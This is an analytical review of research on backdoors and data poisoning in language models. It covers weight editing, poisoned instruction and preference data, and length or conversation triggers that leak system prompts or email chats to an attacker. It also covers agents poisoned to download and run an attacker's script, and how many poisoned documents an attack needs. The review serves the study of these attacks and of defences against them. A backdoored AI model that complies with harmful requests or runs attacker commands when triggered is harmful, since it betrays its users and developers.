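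The reasoning attack showed the opposite pattern. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 included the planted step in 82.5% of its answers but reached the attacker's intended answer in only 8.6%, compared with 38.7% for the 70-billion-weight version. The smaller model followed the false instruction almost as often, but was too poor at arithmetic to carry it out. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting backdoors, cites the benchmark as a sign that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. The reasoning results support this, but the weight-editing results don't.

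Li and colleagues also tested seven defences. The best, CleanGen, cut forced refusals from 84% to 0.09%, but jailbreaking still succeeded 42% of the time. With the other five defences that have reported jailbreaking rates, it succeeded 83% to 86% of the time. Those five made almost no difference, since the benchmark's own jailbreaking results for the same model average 84% without a defence. The paper's comparison of defences makes them look modestly useful because it gives the no-defence rate as 96%, in a column that repeats the figures for a different task, sentiment misclassification.

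### How the surveys divide the field

The surveys sort the same attacks by different properties. Guo and colleagues classify them by stage of development, attacker's role and goal, while Li and colleagues classify them by mechanism. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) sorts them by fine-tuning method, and *Backdoor threats in large language models* (2025) organizes them around the model's life cycle. Fendley and colleagues describe each attack by the data it poisons, its trigger, its payload and how it reaches the victim. They also group the papers under four overlapping themes: concept-based triggers or payloads, stealth, persistence, and unusual tasks.

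These surveys use "data poisoning" to mean different things. Fendley and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker supplies bad data and the victim trains on it. If the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model, they call it model poisoning. BackdoorLLM uses "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker has full control of training and publishes the finished model, and it rates these attacks as highly practical. That rating holds for someone who uploads a model to a public site, but it is little evidence of how practical an attack is for someone who can only slip text into another developer's dataset. Guo and colleagues list Kurita's attack under data poisoning, although it overwrites the trigger word's entry in the weights and the paper's title uses the term "weight poisoning".

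The surveys also differ on whether a backdoor has to be in the model. BackdoorLLM includes the reasoning attack, which changes only the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues cite several similar attacks even though their abstract limits the survey to training-time attacks. Fendley and colleagues exclude prompt-only attacks, which fits the definition of a backdoor as something stored in the weights. This difference in scope accounts for part of the difference between the two yearly counts.

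Surveys of memorisation have a different starting point. The subtitle of *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists mechanisms, measurement and mitigation, a framing that treats memorisation as a property of models that may do harm with or without an attacker. The subject also has its own workshop. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) cites a paper from the First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization, held in Vienna.

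### Two literatures and where they meet

In 2022, Guo and colleagues listed both kinds of attack in one table, with backdoors under integrity and the recovery of training text under privacy. No paper appeared under both headings. The attackers also differed, since a model's publisher planted backdoors while its users recovered text. Backdoor researchers took their vocabulary and success-rate metrics from work on image classifiers, where the main concern was an untrustworthy supplier. Reconstruction researchers built on canaries and differential privacy, which were meant for honest suppliers whose models might leak training data. A paper on one kind of attack could therefore ignore the other without seeming incomplete.

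Backdoor and data-reconstruction research came to share a problem, the privacy backdoor, because people build on pretrained models made by others. Fendley and colleagues' bibliography lists two attacks from 2024 that combine the subjects. Wen and colleagues poisoned pretrained models to make membership inference easier, and He and colleagues used backdoors to steal data. Hintersdorf and colleagues instead used a backdoor to protect privacy, by training a text encoder to treat particular names as neutral phrases such as "a person". Some researchers work on both subjects. Carlini, for example, helped devise the canary test and the web-poisoning attacks, and is a co-author of Wen's paper.

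### What researchers seldom test

Most of the evidence still comes from small open models, which university groups can afford to retrain. BackdoorLLM's data-poisoning comparison uses models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the diffusion studies use models of up to 8 billion. Because the effect of model size varies by attack, we can't assume these results hold for the largest commercial systems.

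Fixed triggers remain the usual choice. Five of BackdoorLLM's eight attacks rely on particular words or tokens, and only 27 of the 65 papers in Fendley and colleagues' review use concepts, such as a topic or a style, anywhere in the attack. A fixed word is easy to insert and count, but easier for a filter to detect. Fendley and colleagues also found almost no work on poisoning by deletion, although developers routinely remove documents from their training data and malicious deletions could look like ordinary cleaning.

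The tests are mostly in English as well. Only one of the 65 papers, a study of Chinese models, has another language in its title. Earlier work cited by Luo and colleagues found that within groups of similar languages, models tend to memorise more from the languages with less training text. Tests in English may therefore understate the privacy risk to people who write in those languages.

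## How is a backdoor put into a language model?

An attacker plants a backdoor by making a model associate a trigger with a payload. The attacker can edit the weights directly or poison the data used for pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training. Data poisoning works if only the trigger predicts the payload in the poisoned examples, because training can then reduce the error on those examples only by making the output depend on the trigger. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so learning the association barely increases the error on them.

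### Altering the weights

An attacker can publish a model with a backdoor in its weights, but users often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which can erase the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, looked for weights whose backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

They began with what a single step of fine-tuning does to the backdoor. Let *L*ₚ be the error on triggered examples, measured against the attacker's chosen label, and let *L*ꜰ be the error on the user's own task. A step of size η changes the backdoor's error by roughly

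change in *L*ₚ ≈ −η (∇*L*ₚ · ∇*L*ꜰ)

where ∇ stands for the gradient. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's error rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised weights at which the gradients conflicted. An attacker usually can't see the user's data, so they also tested the method with a public dataset for a similar task in its place.

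They also replaced the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, with the average embedding of ten words strongly linked to the attacker's label, such as words of praise. Fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that seldom appears in the user's data, so a rare trigger word stays linked to the attacker's label.

The researchers tested the attack on BERT. When they used one set of film reviews in place of the user's data, simple training on poisoned examples flipped only 14.5% of negative reviews to positive after fine-tuning. The combined method flipped all of them, with 92.2% accuracy on clean reviews, compared with 92.9% for an untampered model. The simple method also reached 100% with two other substitute datasets, so the combined method's advantage depended on the data. The combined method also worked when the triggers were the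 names of five technology companies, which suggests that a company could rig a sentiment classifier in its own favour.

The attack was weaker in other settings. On spam detection, it flipped only 57.8% of messages even when the attacker had the user's dataset, perhaps because spam contains many other signs that it is spam. Fine-tuning with larger steps and smaller batches reduced the success rate on film reviews to between 50% and 63%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about two points. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) later reported that weights poisoned by earlier methods were easy to erase. It also found that standard fine-tuning changes only the top layers, those nearest the output, so a backdoor in lower layers could survive.

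An attacker can also calculate the new weights instead of training them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, adapted a technique that other researchers had developed for correcting facts in a model. The technique treats certain layers as a lookup table, in which a weight matrix *W* turns a key *k*, representing the context, into a value *v*, representing what the model recalls. The attacker looks for a small change Δ that satisfies two conditions as nearly as possible:

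- (*W* + Δ) *k* ≈ the payload's value, when *k* represents the trigger
- (*W* + Δ) *k* ≈ *Wk*, for everything else the model knows

Because a trigger's internal representation varies with the text around it, Li and colleagues calculated a separate key from each of 15 poisoned examples, rather than the single key that a fact can have. They report that the edit took about two minutes and that the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on 15 examples, the attack succeeded 74% of the time and cut the model's score on an unrelated question-answering task by about 25%. The weak results for weight editing on Llama-3-8B in the BackdoorLLM benchmark suggest that such near-perfect rates don't carry over reliably to newer models.

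### Poisoning instructions and ratings

Developers collect instruction data from many contributors, including the public. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested an attacker who can add examples to this data but can't see the victim model's weights. The trigger was a name, and the payload was a favourable judgement of any text that mentioned it.

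To choose the most effective examples, they considered a very simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word in a text. Suppose that a poisoned example carries the label "positive". The push that it gives to the trigger's weight is proportional to

*x* × (1 − *p*)

where *x* is the number of times the trigger appears and *p* is the probability that the classifier already gave to "positive". A text that mentions the trigger once and that the classifier rates 95% likely to be positive gives a push of 0.05. One that mentions it three times and looks only 10% likely to be positive gives a push of 2.7, or 54 times as much. The most effective poison therefore repeats the trigger and has a label that the model doesn't expect. Wan and colleagues used this rule to select examples for much larger models, although it describes those models only loosely.

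They trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and put poisoned examples in five of them. They then tested the models on 13 classification tasks not used in training. With enough poisoned examples, models of 3 and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly 100% of negative texts that contained the trigger. According to the abstract, as few as 100 poisoned examples have a consistent effect, which would be about 2% of this small training set. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. Instruction tuning teaches a model to apply what it learns to new tasks, so the backdoor also spread to tasks that the attacker hadn't poisoned.

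These results came from examples with false labels. Wan and colleagues found that the attack was also possible with correct labels, if the attacker chose texts that were only just positive. A human reviewer would find nothing to correct in such examples.

Preference data give the attacker less direct control than instruction data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the annotators' judgements. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who controls some of the ratings can favour bad answers when the trigger is present. Li and colleagues cite BadGPT, an early attack of this kind from 2023, which manipulated preference scores to corrupt the reward model. The reward model must first learn to associate the trigger with the bad answer, and the language model must then learn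 the association from the reward model's scores. The language model must also produce the bad answer during training before the reward model can reinforce it, whereas an attacker who writes instruction data can supply the answer directly.

### From rare words to ordinary conversation

The early attacks mostly used rare words or meaningless strings as triggers, although rare words look out of place. Kurita and colleagues explain that a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, where the owner might notice it, and that fine-tuning would probably overwrite the word's association with the backdoor.

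A familiar name doesn't look odd as a trigger, and it suits an attacker who wants to influence what a model tells the public about a person or company. It works less well for a jailbreak, because a user who triggered the jailbreak by accident might report it.

Other triggers don't depend on particular words, so a search for a fixed string can't find them. In two papers from 2021, Qi and colleagues used a sentence's grammatical structure and its writing style as triggers. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also lists attacks triggered by context, and cites Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection (2024), which targets instruction-tuned models.

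A trigger can also be a property of the conversation as a whole. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 attack split the trigger across several user messages, and a 2026 attack used a turn's position in the conversation as the trigger.

### Input length as a trigger

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process the tokens of an input in parallel and therefore need separate information about their order. Developers provide this information by encoding each token's position, which also lets the model infer the input's length. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used that length as a trigger. The poisoned examples were coherent texts of the trigger length, with only the answers changed.

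In classification tests, 90 poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 91.4%, and a poison rate of about 5% brought it close to 100%. These rates slightly overstate the effect of the poisoning because the payload was one of the task's ordinary answers. In one test, a clean model gave that answer for 25% of the inputs.

Real training data would also contain long texts with correct answers, which contradict the backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples, a backdoor triggered by texts above a certain length still succeeded 94.9% of the time, and one triggered by texts of one exact length succeeded 78.1% of the time.

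The researchers then made the payload a copy of the system prompt, which often contains instructions that a developer wants to keep private. The backdoored models revealed system prompts that were not in their training data, so they had learned to copy whatever instructions were present. The trigger took effect gradually around its threshold. With the threshold set at 64 tokens, the model leaked its prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in every trial at 67.

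This backdoor partly survived clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, though its success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so its accuracy would have given the owner no reason to suspect one.

If a backdoor is triggered by the length of a conversation, nobody has to activate it deliberately, because conversations grow longer as they continue. Wen and colleagues trained a model to write a command that would email the conversation to an attacker once it became long enough. The model did this in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. The last figure comes from only 32 trials. A leak counted as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation. The experiment didn't send any emails, so the damage in a real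 product would depend on whether the software carried out such commands without asking the user.

### A trigger in the model's own reply

Zhang and colleagues placed the trigger in the model's own earlier answer. The user first asks a harmless question that is likely to draw out a particular uncommon word. The model reads its answer as part of the conversation on the next turn, and if the answer contains the word, the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. They trained the model to do this on matched pairs of conversations, one where the earlier answer contains the word and the model complies, and one where the word is missing and the model refuses.

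At a stated poison rate of 5%, the attack success rate ranged from 83.8% to 100% across four open models. This rate counts only conversations in which the model had already produced the trigger word. The models did so in 22% to 60% of trials, so the attack succeeded in only 22% to 56% of trials overall. Zhang and colleagues chose opening questions that often failed to elicit the word because they needed enough conversations without it to check that the models still refused. They report that better questions elicit the word almost every time, and they treat the higher rates as estimates of overall success, which is reasonable only for an attacker who has such questions.

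The stated poison rate is also lower than the share of the training data that the attacker has to supply. It covers only the conversations in which the model complies, but the attacker also writes the matching refusals, so the attacker's share is closer to 10%.

This backdoor poses little risk to an unsuspecting customer, because the same user asks the opening question and makes the harmful request. It mainly helps someone who knows about it get around the model's safety training.

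### Poison that does not contain the trigger

In the attacks on training data described so far, the poisoned examples contain the trigger or have the triggering property, so a developer who knew what to look for could find them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) taught models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response even though neither sequence appeared in the training text.

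Their method, indirect poisoning, relies on the fact that a text affects a model only through the gradient it produces. They calculated the gradient that the secret pair would produce if the model trained on it, then searched for other text with a gradient in nearly the same direction. Their measure of similarity was

cos(∇*L*-secret, ∇*L*-poison)

which is 1 when the two directions are identical. Training on the substitute text then changes the weights in much the same way as training on the secret would.

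Bouaziz and colleagues intended this to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. They gave each model the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely continuations. A random token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in the top 20. For the largest model, the probability of getting such a close match by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

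The poison clearly had an effect, but that figure is not an attack success rate, because a token can be in the top 20 without the model outputting it. Putting the secret directly into the training data worked better than the indirect method, which requires the poisoner to know the victim's tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) and to train a similar model first. It is not yet known whether the association survives post-training.

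Indirect poisoning gets past a filter that searches the training data for the secret, but not one that checks writing quality. The poison reads as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated every sample as low quality. Many developers already filter pretraining text for quality, which makes this version of the attack easy to stop. A search for individual words might also find some of the poison, because a published sample contains a few words of its secret scattered among others. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that later versions could be harder to spot.

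### What happens inside the model

Individual neurons in a language model are harder to interpret than the trigger detectors in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the model's internal activity into simpler parts. At a given point in the model, that activity is a list of numbers *x*, which the autoencoder approximates as

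*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *h* measures how active its feature is. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all the *h* values at zero for any one token. Ideally, each feature then stands for something recognisable.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this tool on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with deliberately harmless backdoors. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

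The researchers first looked for features that detected the triggers. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests, since a feature that responds to any request for French isn't specific to the backdoor. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of its activations that occurred on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts it caught. A perfect detector scores 1. They then tested whether features controlled the output language by setting them to zero on triggered prompts, to see whether the model stayed in English, and adding them to clean prompts, to see whether it switched language.

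In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in three places detected the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. Two of these places were the outputs of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The third was the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Only the residual-stream features gave much control over whether the model produced French. Adding one of them on clean prompts produced French 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the best feature from either of the other places. In the strongest run, setting the selected residual-stream features to zero cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

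A detector that recognizes the trigger well can still fail to control the backdoor, because the trigger leaves traces in many parts of the model and not all of them affect the output. If several components respond to the trigger, removing one component's response may leave enough of the signal in the others to activate the backdoor. The residual stream carries the accumulated signal to later layers, so changing it has more effect than changing a single component.

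Other features only reflect a switch to French that has already happened in earlier layers. In the final layer, the top French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but setting the selected features to zero did not reduce the rate of French, which was 71% before and 77% after.

Antoun and colleagues built on two earlier studies of Gaperon. One found that the triggers use the model's existing language components instead of a separate circuit. The other traced the French backdoor through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens at its last position, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the last feed-forward block turns it into French words.

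German was easier to turn off than on. Setting features to zero reduced German responses to triggered prompts from 92% to none in one run, but in a test of each layer in turn, adding a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. This may be because German made up less than 1% of the training text, so the model had a weaker ability in German for the feature to switch on.

Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger, so the researchers imitated this by training autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. Some of their features could make the model write French or German more than 90% of the time, but these seemed to control the output language in general. Just replacing the model's activity with these autoencoders' approximation of it nearly disabled the French backdoor and completely disabled the German one, so the approximation had lost much of what made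 the triggers work.

The same gap between detection and control affects the evidence on other backdoors. Wen and colleagues tested what triggers their length backdoor by changing the position numbers of tokens in short texts. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, but tripling the spacing between positions triggered the backdoor every time, so the model was responding to the distances between tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a signal associated with refusal in Llama-2-7B was weaker in 95 of 100 conversations when the trigger word replaced a neutral one. They didn't alter the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so the signal may be useful only for detection.

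The Gaperon results come from tests of a harmless payload in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tried a 24-billion-parameter version but could not train the autoencoders reliably. A backdoor that releases behaviour suppressed by safety training may take a different path through the model.

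## How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

Early research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into chatbots using clean data. They first trained the models on examples of good answers, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The attacker didn't know the chatbot's template, so the poisoned documents used the templates of five other models.

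Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoors, which were meant to make the model output gibberish, copy the prompt, or comply with harmful requests. They also tried to give the model a false belief or a preference for one product, without using a trigger. After post-training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The prompt-copying backdoor and the planted beliefs also had measurable effects, but the backdoor for harmful requests did not persist. The gibberish backdoor persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001%. The researchers counted an attack as persistent if the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean one, so a persistent attack was not necessarily reliable.

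A rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens in this experiment and would come to 10 billion in a dataset of 10 trillion. If attackers needed a fixed share, the growth of training sets would protect the largest models. The experiment could not test whether they do, because every model trained on the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in a later study, calls the percentage assumption unrealistic because it implies volumes of poison that would probably never exist.

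### Counting documents instead of percentages

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, repeating each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

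The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To detect gibberish in the models' output, the researchers measured its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability a language model gives the *i*-th token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

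The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of the larger model's training data would take 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many.

The researchers tested no counts between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the exact threshold could still vary with model size within that range. But the backdoors also began working at similar points in training, after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues note that the clean data rarely contains the trigger, and that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the clean data.

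Researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. When these examples were packed densely into batches, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate weight updates.

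Fine-tuning gave similar results. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The size of each training step mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 on the smallest dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The number is therefore nearly constant for a given training setup, but an attacker can't assume it will be the same for another.

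### What the 250-document result does not show

Press accounts claimed much more than the experiment showed. AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* claimed that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any AI model. The headline of *Data poisoning AI*, from the Italian outlet Digitalic, also applied the number to any AI, although the article acknowledged that the researchers could not confirm the trend for larger models. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warned that malicious inputs can stay in a system indefinitely.

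The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the backdoor in the main experiment only made models produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not turn the 72 models into assistants, and they say they have not tested whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They inserted the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get enough text past web filters.

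Their experiments suggest that backdoors may not be permanent. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. In another test, they poisoned the start of fine-tuning for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and clean examples later in the run reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

They also simulated safety training by fine-tuning the German-backdoored models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 of these examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The test favored the defender, because the new examples directly contradicted the payload, which a real developer would not know.

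### Backdoors that make an agent run commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their target was an agent that writes terminal commands, and they wanted it to download and run a script from an attacker's server. The attacker could then change the script at any time without touching the model again.

The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of training on example answers, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks whose results software could check.

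The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned text. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how a system works, for example in a note about a software change. Both kinds covered many topics and styles so that the model would learn the association rather than memorize one document.

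They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user who works there might supply without the attacker's help. The backdoor worked about as well on file paths that did not appear in the poisoned data as on paths that did.

The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. Each cell shows the percentage of prompts that produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, followed by the percentage of single attempts that produced it.

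| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company path, declarations | 13.1 / 0.7 | 51.9 / 10.9 | 92.7 / 50.9 |
| Rare string, declarations | 2.1 / 0.1 | 4.0 / 0.4 | 10.5 / 1.8 |
| Company path, demonstrations | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 0.1 |
| Rare string, demonstrations | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of reply, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something closer to a belief. Post-training can show the model how to use a terminal without contradicting that belief. This would also explain why the backdoor often became stronger when the model learned to follow instructions. With the company path and declarations, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining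 and 92.0% after training on example answers, and the remaining stages barely changed it.

The comparison between triggers is less clear, because some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the kind of task rather than the trigger. The rare-string tests used routine tasks, such as checking files, and the researchers removed requests to download or install software. The company-path tests used requests to set up systems, and the published example asks for a remote setup script. The malicious command fits a setup request much better than a routine task. Clean models never produced the command, so the poison was necessary, but the reported controls do not include the same setup requests without the company's name.

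### One success in 32 attempts

The 92.7% figure does not mean that the agent would produce the command 92.7% of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

At *p* = 5%, this comes to about 81%. The researchers counted a success when the command appeared in the agent's output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (2026), rightly warned that 92.7% was neither the chance of success in a single run nor the share of scripts that ran. For the company-path trigger with declarations, an AI judge rated 98.5% of a sample of the commands as likely to work if run.

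Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't mind which user is affected. The single-attempt rates of 50.9% and 1.8% are more useful for judging the risk in a particular run.

The formula also shows that the chance of success varied between prompts. If the rare string had a 1.8% chance of working on every prompt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes were therefore concentrated in a small group of prompts, where the backdoor worked in about 17% of attempts on average. On the other prompts, all 32 attempts failed, so an attacker would gain more from trying many different tasks than from repeating the same one.

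### Similar budgets, different results

Hu and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model to as little as 0.0005%, using declarations and the rare string. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is 500,000 tokens, or 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each. Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents contained a similar total, 420,000 tokens.

Souly and colleagues' budget was enough to produce gibberish at every model size, but in the agent experiment the malicious command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. At the full 0.1% rate, the command had appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 20.0% of prompts in the corresponding run, which was the best of three runs that averaged 10.5%. With only 250 of the short documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, including one that used the company-path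 trigger on the largest model.

The near-constant count therefore seems to hold for simple payloads, but it does not establish how much poisoned data other backdoors need. Almost any random text counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce a specific web address inside a working command. Souly and colleagues also measured their gibberish backdoor before post-training, while the agent's backdoor had to survive post-training. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training with about a million poisoned tokens.

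We can't yet say whether the agent attack needs a larger fixed number of poisoned documents or a minimum share of the data. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents but on 0.8% with 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since each result comes from one run. With 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, and on 0.6% in the smallest model, trained on 15 billion. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains these results, and the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model at the full poison rate varied from 0.3% to 9.4%.

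### Do larger models need less poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data. They considered malicious fine-tuning, careless data curation and deliberate contamination, and found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from very little exposure. Similarly, the attack in the agent experiment grew stronger with each increase in model size, over a much narrower range of sizes, when all models trained on the same amounts of text and poison.

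In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were trained on more clean data, and the attack succeeded about as often. These findings are compatible if larger models learn the poison faster while the additional clean text slightly weakens it. The attacker would then not need more poisoned documents for a larger model, and a larger training set would offer more places to insert them.

Studies differ on whether larger models are more likely to retain planted behaviour after post-training. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of backdoors planted by fine-tuning, found that they were more likely to persist in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a preference without a trigger, which larger models lost more completely after instruction tuning. Perhaps clean instructions can correct a general preference because they affect the same everyday behaviour, while a backdoor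 is inactive without its trigger and so goes uncorrected. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting both in the same models. The largest models in the agent and preference experiments had 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively, which is too small to establish a trend for the largest commercial models.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Both ways of measuring a budget assume that clean data either weakens the poison or has no effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data created a backdoor that the poison could not create alone.

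Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with one particular first name. The 5,000 examples it produced contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't display it, if the model starts from the same weights as the one that wrote the data. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the 5,000 examples alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users or for no named user, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the chosen name, and never if it didn't.

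Longer training does not explain the change. The same 5,000 examples had no effect when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as on the large mixture. With twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean data, the model produced German at most 4.0% of the time. In datasets fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

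The explanation that Clarke and colleagues offer uses ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum to data while penalising the squares of the weights. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with German. As an illustration, suppose that the task has nine features and the name has one, and that their weights must add up to 1:

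*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₉ + *w*-name = 1

The penalty is smallest when every weight is 0.1. The name then contributes only 0.1 on an unrelated question, too little to change the answer. Clean examples have the nine task features but no German, so they add a condition:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₉ = 0

The clean examples rule out the task as the explanation, so the trigger name must now have a weight of 1. This also explains why the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, and why it was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own, and adding it to the mixture weakened the backdoor.

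The effect also occurs without copying a trait from another model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples of obsolete bird names, each paired with the trigger name. The model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of triggered answers, and in 71.9% after they added 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In Gemma-3-4b, a smaller Google model, 600 poisoned examples in the largest mixture produced the persona 77.3% of the time, while 100 in a mixture of the same size produced it 7.7% of the time.

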